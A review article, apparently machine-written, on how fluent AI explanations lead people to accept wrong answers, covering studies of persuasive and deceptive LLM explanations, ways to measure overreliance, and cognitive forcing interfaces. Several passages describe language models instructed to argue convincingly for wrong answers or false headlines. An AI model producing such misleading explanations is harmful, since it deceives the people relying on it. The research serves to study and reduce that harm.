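# Interventions against overreliance on persuasive AI explanations

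## How explanations lead people to accept wrong AI answers

Overreliance on AI means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Chatbots and other systems built on large language models (programs that learn to write from vast amounts of text) explain their answers in fluent prose, and people who read these explanations tend to accept more answers, including wrong ones. Researchers in computer science, medicine and economics have tried many changes to the interface or the explanation that might prevent this. A useful change leads people to accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more correct ones, which is harder than making them warier of all answers.

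*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how an explanation can make a wrong diagnosis look right. A patient's heart trace has a raised section, known as ST elevation. An AI system diagnoses a heart attack and explains that ST elevation indicates a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The patient actually has pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, which can mimic a heart attack. A junior doctor with no senior colleague at hand could confirm that the section is raised and that textbooks connect this sign with heart attacks, but these checks would not reveal the error, because every statement in the explanation holds up.

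If the doctor accepts the AI's wrong answer, that is overreliance. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting an AI's answer when it is correct. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) place the two at opposite ends of a spectrum of trust, from users who don't notice a system's errors to users who ignore its correct recommendations. The two errors can be measured separately with the wrong-acceptance rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accept, and the correct-acceptance rate, which is the share of its correct answers that they accept. The explanation in the example is also one-sided, meaning that it argues only for the AI's answer, and it never mentions pericarditis.

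### Persuasive and faithful explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer. The field of explainable AI developed around the aim of producing such explanations. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that a language model's explanation need not be faithful, because the text can resemble a chain of reasoning and persuade like one without revealing anything about how the model reached its answer.

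Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, separated persuasiveness from faithfulness by choosing wrong answers and telling models to argue for them. The explanations could not be faithful because the models had never reached those answers. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of. GPT-3.5 was told to defend the wrong option, "trouble", so it wrote about the issues and conflicts that governments face and declared the option definitely correct. Across 500 such questions, crowdworkers rated how convincing the wrong answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53, while those by Claude and GPT-3.5 raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10 points, respectively. The wrong answers were close to correct, which makes them easier to defend than obvious errors. The models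 usually defended them by selecting favorable evidence and subtly changing what the question asked.

A faithful explanation might have helped the junior doctor. If it had shown that the system relied almost entirely on the ST segment, the doctor would have known what to examine next.

### Why a reason raises acceptance

One account starts from fluency. In conversation between people, a smooth explanation carries some information, because a person who is guessing tends to hesitate and hedge. Language models write smoothly whether they are right or wrong, and readers go on treating the quality of the prose as a sign of competence. Khanna and colleagues put this into a formula. A reader gives the AI's answer a probability *p* before seeing the advice, there are *n* possible answers, and the AI's known accuracy is μ. After reading the advice and the explanation, the reader's probability becomes

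$$\frac{p\,\mu\,w}{p\,\mu\,w + (1-p)\,\frac{1-\mu}{n-1}}, \qquad w = e^{\lambda q}$$

where *q* is the perceived quality of the explanation and λ the reader's susceptibility to it. With *w* = 1 this is Bayes's rule, the correct way to update on the advice. Take five options, an AI that is right 73% of the time, and a reader who starts at 30%. The correct update leads to 82%. If a good explanation doubles the weight (*w* = 2), the reader arrives at 90%, as if the AI were 84% accurate. The extra weight is an error only if explanations are equally good for right and wrong answers. The model takes that as a premise, and an AI that wrote noticeably worse explanations for its mistakes would break it.

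Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgement close to the first value one sees. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and primary care doctors when the suggestion was wrong. However, anchoring cannot be the only cause, because explanations still swayed participants in studies by Khanna and colleagues and by Danry and colleagues, where participants recorded their own judgement before seeing any advice.

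The remaining account is that users rely on general rules of thumb. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) draws on dual-process theory, which holds that people mostly think fast, using shortcuts. On this view, users form an overall opinion of the AI's competence and follow or ignore its advice on that basis, without weighing each explanation. An explanation could then make users more likely to accept the advice just by being present. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues in which people complied with a request more often when it came with a reason, even a trivial one.

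These accounts differ on whether wording should matter. If rhetoric persuades people, stronger rhetoric should raise acceptance further, but if giving a reason is enough, plain wording should work about as well.

### Neutral against persuasive wording

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied the wording of AI explanations in an experiment with 320 online participants. Half judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about three-quarters of the time on incomes and two-thirds of the time on students. In each task, one group saw only the prediction, and three other groups also read an explanation that GPT-4o had been told to write in a neutral,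 persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers kept only cases where the prediction was the same in every style. Each participant decided 20 cases after six practice cases, and learned after each one whether the decision was correct.

The researchers had preregistered two hypotheses, that more persuasive text would raise reliance (the share of cases in which people followed the AI) and that it would lower accuracy. Neither held. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Reliance did differ, but it was highest with the neutral text, the only style that raised it significantly above the level with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with the mildly persuasive text was close to significant, and reliance tapered off with the extreme text, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. These results fit the rules-of-thumb account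 better than a theory of rhetoric, although GPT-4o's neutral prose is also fluent, so fluency may still have played a part.

An exploratory analysis split the cases by whether the AI was right. Participants who saw only the prediction followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on correct ones, and in some cases more, so people told the two apart less well. Unchanged accuracy is poor evidence that explanations do no harm, because this can happen without a visible change in accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation raises both acceptance rates by five points, accuracy changes by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 points, which is probably too small to detect in an experiment with 80 people per style.

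Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down without making them more accurate. Timing started only after the whole text had appeared, so the gradual display of the words cannot explain the delay. The share of participants who scored higher than the AI was 30% with the bare prediction and 31% with neutral text, compared with 22.5% and 24% with the two persuasive styles, but these differences could be due to chance.

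### Gains when the AI is right, losses when it is wrong

Khanna and colleagues mainly compared results for correct and incorrect AI advice. They gave 257 medical students in Wuhan, China, 15 cases each, with five possible medicines per case. The students divided 100 percentage points among the medicines, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again, with payments that rewarded honest probabilities. Some students saw the advice alone, and others saw it with an explanation. GPT-4o answered 73.4% of the question bank correctly, while the students scored 61.7% on a preliminary test.

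Explanations raised the probability that students assigned to the correct medicine from 87.4% to 93.7% when the AI was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the AI was wrong. These figures measure belief in the correct option, which is close to acceptance but not identical to it. They are also averages, and results differed greatly between students who had the right answer before the advice and those who did not.

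| Student's first answer | AI's advice | Probability on correct medicine, advice alone | Probability on correct medicine, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Across all cases, explanations produced a net gain of 3.3 points. If the gain when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong stayed constant, and every point counted equally, explanations would help on average for any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time. Students who already had the right answer stood to gain 0.6 points when the AI was right and lose 14.4 when it was wrong. The AI would therefore have to be right on more than about 96% of their cases for explanations to help them on average.

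Much of the overreliance also came from the AI's advice itself, even without explanations. Khanna and colleagues inferred how accurate students believed the AI to be from how far their probabilities moved. Without explanations, the figure was 83.9% when the AI was right and 75.8% when it was wrong, both above the true 73%. Explanations raised these figures to 88.2% and 79.2%.

Half of the students saw the advice as percentages, such as 70% for one medicine and 30% for another, instead of a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages made explanations more harmful, because the loss from explanations of wrong advice was 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 points without. That conclusion may be too strong, because among students who read explanations of wrong advice, those who saw percentages still put more on the correct medicine (11.6%) than those who saw a single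 recommendation (7.3%).

Other medical experiments show more consistently that explanations hurt when the AI is wrong than that they help when it is right. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students that misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students read chest X-rays with AI help, and explanations in words led to overreliance. Even factually correct explanations misled them when the AI's conclusion was wrong, as in the pericarditis case. Expertise seems to offer some protection. Xu and colleagues report that language-model explanations helped lay people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, whereas experienced primary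 care doctors benefited either way.

### Explanations of false headlines

The AI in the medical experiments made its own mistakes, but Danry and colleagues created the mistakes deliberately, which let them measure what an explanation adds to a wrong label. They showed 589 people in the United States 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their rating. About half of the feedback was wrong. One group saw only a "true" or "false" label, while the other also read an explanation that GPT-3 had written to fit the label. For a false headline about an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", the explanation described a nationwide bus tour by Planned Parenthood with a stop in Raleigh, which participants had little chance of checking during the experiment.

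Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines (a regression coefficient of 0.71 on the five-point scale) and lowered belief in true ones (−1.72). Adding explanations strengthened these effects by 0.32 and 0.72, respectively. As with the medical students, most of the change came from the answer itself, and the explanation added to it.

The paper's title refers to a different comparison, between deceptive and honest explanations. Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this is because false claims are more novel and stir more emotion. Another possibility is that honest feedback often confirmed what people already believed, so their ratings had less room to change. This comparison was not preregistered, and it is weaker evidence than the comparison between labels and explanations.

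People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by wrong labels given without an explanation, as the rules-of-thumb account predicts, but trust did not predict how much an explanation added to this effect. Explanations persuaded less when they were logically invalid, meaning that their content would not support the label even if true. Readers evidently take in some of the content, so the mere presence of a reason cannot fully explain why explanations persuade. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no significant difference.

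### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), which the press covered in 2026, extends the argument from the laboratory to working evaluators. The study took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

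Over 3,002 decisions, adding rationales to the AI's recommendations made evaluators follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions. The working paper's abstract reports that evaluators with AI help sided with the AI 19 percentage points more often. As worded, this much-quoted figure covers both the group that saw rationales and the group that saw only recommendations, so it does not measure the effect of rationales alone. The effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection.

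The newer version of the paper reports worse results for rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that bare recommendations improved decision quality but rationales did not. Evaluators who read rationales overrode fewer bad recommendations and rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The study measures correctness only against the panel's opinion, which is a less reliable standard for early-stage ideas than an answer key is for a medical exam.

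### Families of intervention

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by adding a delay or requiring them to give their own answer first. Other designs reduce the time and effort needed to check whether an answer is correct. Some change the explanation so that it compares the AI's answer with a particular alternative (a contrastive explanation) or gives arguments for and against the answer (a two-sided explanation). Critiques point out specific faults in an answer, and in debates two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. Uncertainty displays show the user how likely the answer is to be correct. Selective interventions are used only where a mistake, or a user's uncritical acceptance of one, seems likely.

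## How to tell whether an intervention works

Many experiments cannot show whether an intervention makes people accept less wrong AI advice without also making them accept less correct advice, because they rely on one overall figure: how often people agreed with the AI, how much they said they trusted it, or how many decisions they got right. Any of these can improve while people get no better at spotting errors.

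### What overall figures hide

The rate at which people agree with an AI does not show whether an intervention works. If a warning reduces agreement with a chatbot from 80% of its answers to 70%, people may have stopped accepting wrong answers or correct ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that agreement also does not separate people who followed the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. Some researchers therefore record a first answer and measure how often people switch to the AI's answer or, for numerical estimates, how far they move towards its figure. Both methods show that the AI influenced people, but not whether it led them to the right answer.

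Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), accounting for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People can also find an AI's help more useful without a detectable gain in accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people answered questions from a law-school admission test with AI help. When the help included expert-written explanations, 63% found it useful, compared with 45% when it included only a confidence score, but accuracy did not differ detectably between the two groups (p = 0.87).

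When an AI is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers is likely to raise their average accuracy, so a rise doesn't by itself show that they are better at catching its errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw the car's photographs and specifications, along with a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that this verdict was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the verdict, while others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both. Average accuracy was 61.8% with the verdict alone and 66.9% with everything. However, a person who accepted every verdict would have scored 75%, more than any group's average,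 while catching none of the errors.

### The two-by-two table

The way out is to sort decisions by whether the AI was right and whether the person accepted its answer. For the group that saw only the bare verdict, the table looks like this, as percentages of all decisions:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 50.8% | 24.2% (underreliance) |
| AI wrong | 14.1% (overreliance) | 10.9% |

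Each acceptance rate comes from one row. The correct-acceptance rate is 50.8 out of 75, or 68%, and the wrong-acceptance rate is 14.1 out of 25, or 56%. In the group that saw everything, the rates were 77% and 65%, both about nine points higher. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the fuller displays made people agree more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

The change in wrong acceptance across the four groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.218), but this is weak evidence of no effect. Each person saw only about four wrong verdicts, so the experiment measured wrong acceptance much less precisely than correct acceptance. When the researchers pooled the groups that saw separate verdicts and compared them with those that did not, they detected a rise in wrong acceptance (p = 0.040).

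Many studies do not report both overreliance and underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen measured overreliance directly, and only eight measured underreliance. If an experiment reports only overreliance, an intervention that made people reject all of the AI's advice would appear to work perfectly.

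False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it is calculated from a column of the table instead of a row. With the bare verdict it was 14.1 out of 64.9, or 21.7%. With everything on display it was also 21.7%, because people accepted more correct verdicts as well as more wrong ones. False trust also falls when the AI improves, even if its users do not change. With the same two acceptance rates and an AI that was right 95% of the time, it would be about 4%. This makes it a poor way to compare interventions tested with different AI systems, though a hospital might want to know what share of the diagnoses its doctors accept are wrong.

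The table assumes that an answer is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects all of it. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that both assumptions often fail in conversations with language models, because a reply can be partly right and a user may adopt two of its sentences and ignore the rest. They suggest measuring acceptance of each part separately, or planting known errors and tracking whether people check them.

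### First answers and final answers

A person who accepts a correct answer may have known it already. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that leave such cases out by comparing the person's answer before the advice with the final one. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas, which in words are:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases: first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right}}{\text{cases: first answer wrong, AI right}}$$

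$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases: first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right}}{\text{cases: first answer right, AI wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance measures how often people let the AI correct their wrong answers, and relative self-reliance measures how often they keep a correct answer when the AI contradicts it. An intervention should raise at least one without lowering the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples did not meet this standard. They led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, although the size of both differences was very uncertain.

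These measures ignore cases in which the person and the AI are both wrong at the start, although an explanation may do harm there by confirming the mistake. They also require a first answer from the person, which 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected. But requiring a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, so an experiment that uses these measures may reduce the overreliance it is meant to detect. Its results might not apply to a chatbot that answers straight away.

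Error recovery means both rejecting a wrong answer and finding the right one. In the used-car experiment, rejecting the wrong answer was enough, because a person who rejected "reasonable" had to choose "overpriced". But a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis still has to choose among many others, most of which are also wrong.

### Separating discrimination from suspicion

If an intervention makes people accept fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones, they may have become better at telling the two apart, or they may only have become more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on radar, distinguishes between these explanations. It assumes that people judge how likely each answer is to be correct and accept it if it seems likely enough. Correct answers seem more likely to be correct on average, but some wrong answers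 look better than some correct ones.

Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression of a correct answer and that of a wrong one, in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c* for "criterion", is the point at which the person starts to accept, measured from halfway between those averages. If *H* is the correct-acceptance rate and *F* the wrong-acceptance rate, then

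$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A person who cannot tell correct answers from wrong ones has a d′ of zero. A negative *c* means a general readiness to accept, and a rising *c* means growing suspicion.

Take people who accept 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and two interventions that both reduce wrong acceptance to 40%:

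| | Correct-acceptance rate | Wrong-acceptance rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Warning label | 78% | 40% | 1.03 | −0.26 |
| Easier checking | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

The warning label has only made people more suspicious. They now demand a stronger impression before they accept anything, and they are no better at recognising errors. With easier checking, people reject just as many wrong answers and lose no correct ones, so d′ rises by half. (Their *c* rises as well, simply because they accept fewer answers overall.)

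The difference between the two acceptance rates is a misleading measure of discrimination here. It grows from 30 points without an intervention to 38 points with the warning label, but only because rates near 100% have less room to change than rates near 50%.

The same calculation for the used-car experiment gives a d′ of 0.31 when people saw only the verdict and 0.38 when they saw everything, while *c* falls from −0.31 to −0.56. The main change was that people accepted answers more readily. These figures are rough because calculating d′ requires assuming that impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. d′ also becomes infinite for anyone who accepts all the wrong answers or none of them, which can easily happen when each person sees only four wrong answers.

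### The break-even rule

An intervention that only makes people suspicious can still be worth having if the AI is wrong often enough. Suppose it cuts the wrong-acceptance rate by *W* percentage points and the correct-acceptance rate by *C* points, and the AI is right with probability *a*. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − *a* of the total, so the gain is (1 − *a*)*W*. The loss on correct answers is *aC*. The intervention improves people's judgements on balance only if

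$$(1-a)\,W > a\,C, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a < \frac{W}{W+C}$$

If *W* is 10 and *C* is 5, the threshold is 10/15, or 67%. The intervention reduces acceptance of wrong advice twice as much as acceptance of correct advice, but it still does more harm than good with any AI that is right more than two-thirds of the time.

This treats both mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as rejecting a correct one, the gain grows by a factor of *k* and the threshold becomes

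$$a < \frac{kW}{kW+C}$$

With *k* = 5, the same intervention breaks even at 50/55, or 91%. Whether an intervention counts as a success can therefore depend on *k*. An experiment can't determine *k*, because it depends on how harmful the mistakes are in the setting where people will use the AI.

When a change raises both acceptance rates, the rule is reversed, and the change helps only if the AI is more accurate than the threshold. In the used-car experiment, the full display raised correct acceptance by 9.6 points and wrong acceptance by 8.4, so it would improve average accuracy with any AI that was right more than 47% of the time. If overpaying for a car were five times as bad as passing up a fair price, and all the AI's errors were of the kind that lead to overpaying, the threshold would be 81%. The display would then have done more harm than good in the experiment, where the AI was right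 75% of the time.

Many experiments use an AI that is wrong far more often than a good current system. In the main experiment by Danry and colleagues, about half of the feedback was wrong. Researchers need the extra errors to measure an effect, because a person who judges 20 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time will see only one error on average. But the high error rate makes interventions that increase suspicion look better than they would with a more accurate AI. For every 1,000 answers from an AI that is right half the time, the intervention with *W* = 10 and *C* = 5 prevents 50 wrong acceptances and causes 25 wrong rejections. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the same intervention prevents 10 wrong acceptances and causes 45 wrong rejections.

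If researchers report both acceptance rates, readers can redo this calculation for a more accurate system. The result is only approximate, because the rates may change with the system's accuracy. People who see an error in every other answer probably stay more alert than people who see one a week.

### When people cannot replace the answer they reject

The rule counts every rejected wrong answer as a full gain, which overstates the benefit if people then fail to find the right answer. If they find it with probability *r*, and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the threshold for increasing the number of correct final answers is *rW*/(*rW* + *C*). An *r* below 1 therefore has the same effect as a cost ratio below 1. This matters most on problems that are hard for people but not for the AI.

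Medical diagnosis may be becoming such a problem. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

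Suppose doctors used this system on 1,000 complex cases, and an intervention with *W* = 10 and *C* = 5 made them warier. They would reject 17 more of its 170 wrong diagnoses and about 42 more of its 830 correct ones. If they then found the right diagnosis themselves 36% of the time, they would fix about 6 of the 17, so the intervention would reduce the number of correct diagnoses by roughly 35. The loss could be larger, since the cases the AI gets wrong are probably harder than average for doctors too.

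It could also be smaller in a real hospital, where a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can call in a specialist. The study used simulated cases and compared the system with physicians working alone. It also tested the AI and the physicians separately, so it didn't measure how often doctors would override the AI's advice, but it does show how much they could lose by overriding it when it was right.

### The choice of baseline

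Both *W* and *C* are differences from some other condition, and the choice of that condition can reverse the conclusion about whether an intervention works. Bansal and colleagues made this point in 2021 about research that seemed to show that explanations help. In the earlier experiments they collected, people who saw an AI's answers with explanations did better than people working alone, but the AI alone did better still. In one experiment on spotting deceptive reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87.0%. People could have improved just by following the much more accurate AI, whatever its explanations were like.

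Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for experiments in which the AI was about as accurate as the people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, which for reviews meant highlighted words or phrases. On beer reviews, where the AI was right 84% of the time, people working alone scored 82%. Those with the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw a one-sided explanation reached 88%. People who saw this explanation therefore scored six points higher than those working alone, but no higher than those who saw the AI's answer and confidence score without it.

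No type of explanation improved accuracy significantly over the confidence score in any of the three tasks. One-sided explanations generally helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The exception was book reviews, where people who saw these explanations did better on the AI's mistakes, perhaps because most of those mistakes were easy to see.

A design meant to reduce overreliance can look better than it is when it is compared only with a one-sided explanation, because one-sided explanations tend to make people accept more wrong answers. In a pilot with beer reviews, highlighting the evidence for both possible answers misled people less than highlighting only the evidence for the AI's answer. An experiment that compared only these two versions, and only on the AI's mistakes, would have favoured the two-sided one. Over all the reviews, however, the one-sided version did better,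 and neither version significantly improved accuracy over showing the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive design that showed arguments for both leading answers when the AI's confidence was low and only for the AI's own answer otherwise. On reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were in the low-confidence half, so the extra arguments appeared in most of the cases where people needed them. People agreed with the AI less often in the low-confidence cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. The researchers suggest that the design may have made people suspicious without helping them solve the task, which would be a failure of error recovery.

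The right baseline depends on the decision. A clinic deciding whether to buy an AI system needs a comparison with doctors working alone. A company whose chatbot already gives arguments for its answers can reasonably compare a new design with the current one, but it should also test answers without explanations, since removing the explanation is probably the easiest intervention. Where the AI could act without a person, the AI's accuracy alone is also a baseline. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone.

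## Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing, the practice of making people think before they can accept an answer, comes from aviation and medicine. A doctor, for example, may have to work through a checklist, pause to reconsider the case (a diagnostic time-out) or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Medical researchers turned to such steps because they had evidence that doctors who make diagnostic errors often know enough to find the right diagnosis but put the information together badly or stop looking too soon. *To Trust or to Think*, in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice, reports that studies suggest steps at the moment of decision improve accuracy more than teaching doctors about these biases in advance.

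The AI version is based on the same assumption as the medical one. If people accept wrong answers because they follow a rule of thumb about the AI's competence, a step that interrupts the rule should lead them to use what they know. The step should help much less when people know too little to judge the answer.

### How each design interrupts acceptance

In the answer-first design, a person decides alone, then sees the AI's answer and explanation, and can revise the decision. This is meant to prevent anchoring, because the person has already recorded an answer before seeing the AI's. A disagreement should also make people curious about the AI's reasons. The design would help the junior doctor with the misleading heart trace if the doctor had first thought of pericarditis, but if the doctor had already thought of a heart attack, the AI would only confirm that diagnosis.

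A waiting period is a gentler intervention. The screen shows a message that the AI is processing, and the answer appears after, say, 30 seconds. People are supposed to use this time to form a guess, then check whether the explanation supports it, but nothing requires them to.

Other interfaces hide the AI's answer until the person clicks a button. People may be more inclined to read an explanation they have asked for. The button also guards against underreliance, since people may resist unrequested advice that contradicts their first idea.

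A partial explanation gives only some of the AI's reasoning. To follow the argument, the reader has to fill in the missing steps and may notice that they don't lead to the AI's answer. A related design turns the explanation into a question. For example, the AI asks whether the evidence supports a claim instead of saying that it doesn't. In a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, cited in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), such questions helped people judge arguments better than ordinary explanations did.

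With written justification, people see the AI's answer and then must write down why they accept or reject it. Research on learning suggests that people notice gaps in their reasoning when they put it into words, so a person who can't think of a reason to accept an answer might reconsider.

### The nutrition experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the first three designs with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Participants saw photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Both choices came from lists of about ten options.

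A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. It was correct for 75% of the meals. For the others, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second-largest source, which contained few. Participants could catch this error by looking at the photograph and noticing that, for instance, the rice was missing from the AI's list. The task suited cognitive forcing well because it required attention more than expertise.

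Some participants had no AI. Two explanation designs showed the AI's suggestions and reasons immediately, and one of them added a confidence score whenever the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs showed the suggestions and reasons only after participants gave a first answer, waited 30 seconds or clicked to see them. Each participant used two designs and was scored on twelve meals with each. The AI was wrong about three of the twelve. The results below are for the first choice, which ingredient to remove. The last row is not in the paper but follows from the first two.

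| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, AI right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, lowered the rate at which they accepted wrong suggestions by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003). Most of the people who stopped following the AI also found the right ingredient. But the cognitive forcing group as a whole still did much worse than participants without any AI, who were right on 49% of the same meals.

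The results for the whole decision, including the replacement, were weaker. Participants followed the AI's wrong advice in full on 26% of the meals with forcing and 30% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Forcing did significantly increase how often they made the best choice, from 3% to 9%. The paper's main finding, that forcing reduces overreliance, therefore depends on the results for the ingredient step.

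Forcing did not significantly improve overall performance on either measure, and the table shows a likely reason. On meals where the AI was right, picking the right ingredient meant accepting its suggestion, so the last row gives the correct-acceptance rate, which fell by about five points. Under the break-even rule, gaining 19 points on the AI's errors and losing 5 elsewhere improves the total only if the AI is right less than 19/(19 + 5), or 79%, of the time. This AI was right 75% of the time, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. Over 1,000 meals with an AI that was right 95% of the time, forcing would produce about 10 more right picks on the AI's errors and about 48 fewer on the other meals. This estimate is fragile because the five-point drop comes from rounded averages, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos did not test whether it was larger than chance.

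Still, forcing did more than make people suspicious. Calculated from the two acceptance rates, their ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, while the criterion *c* moved from about −0.5 to −0.2, meaning they also became less inclined to accept suggestions in general. If forcing had only made people ignore the AI and answer alone in some cases, they would have had to do this nearly half the time to raise the share of right picks on the AI's errors from 8% to 27%. On the meals where the AI was right, people without it found the right ingredient only 40% of the time, so the share of right picks there would have dropped from 72% to about 57%. It dropped only to 67%, so participants seem to have kept many of the good suggestions while rejecting bad ones.

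The differences between the three forcing designs were not significant, so the experiment did not show which worked best. It also did not establish why they worked. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that forcing may have changed behaviour by making the task harder.

### What people thought of it

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos report a trade-off between how well a design prevents overreliance and how much people like it. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 against 2.64). Average trust and preference were slightly lower with forcing, but not significantly. The stronger evidence for the trade-off is that lower ratings for trust and preference correlated with better performance when the AI was wrong. Part of this correlation may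 reflect differences between people, since someone who distrusts AI will probably give it a low rating and accept fewer of its mistakes whatever the interface.

The researchers also examined whether the benefits varied with need for cognition, a personality trait that *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* defines as willingness to take on demanding mental work that nobody requires. Participants answered four questions about it, and the researchers split them into a high-scoring and a low-scoring half.

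| When the AI was wrong | High scorers, explanation | High scorers, forcing | Low scorers, explanation | Low scorers, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Best complete decision | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

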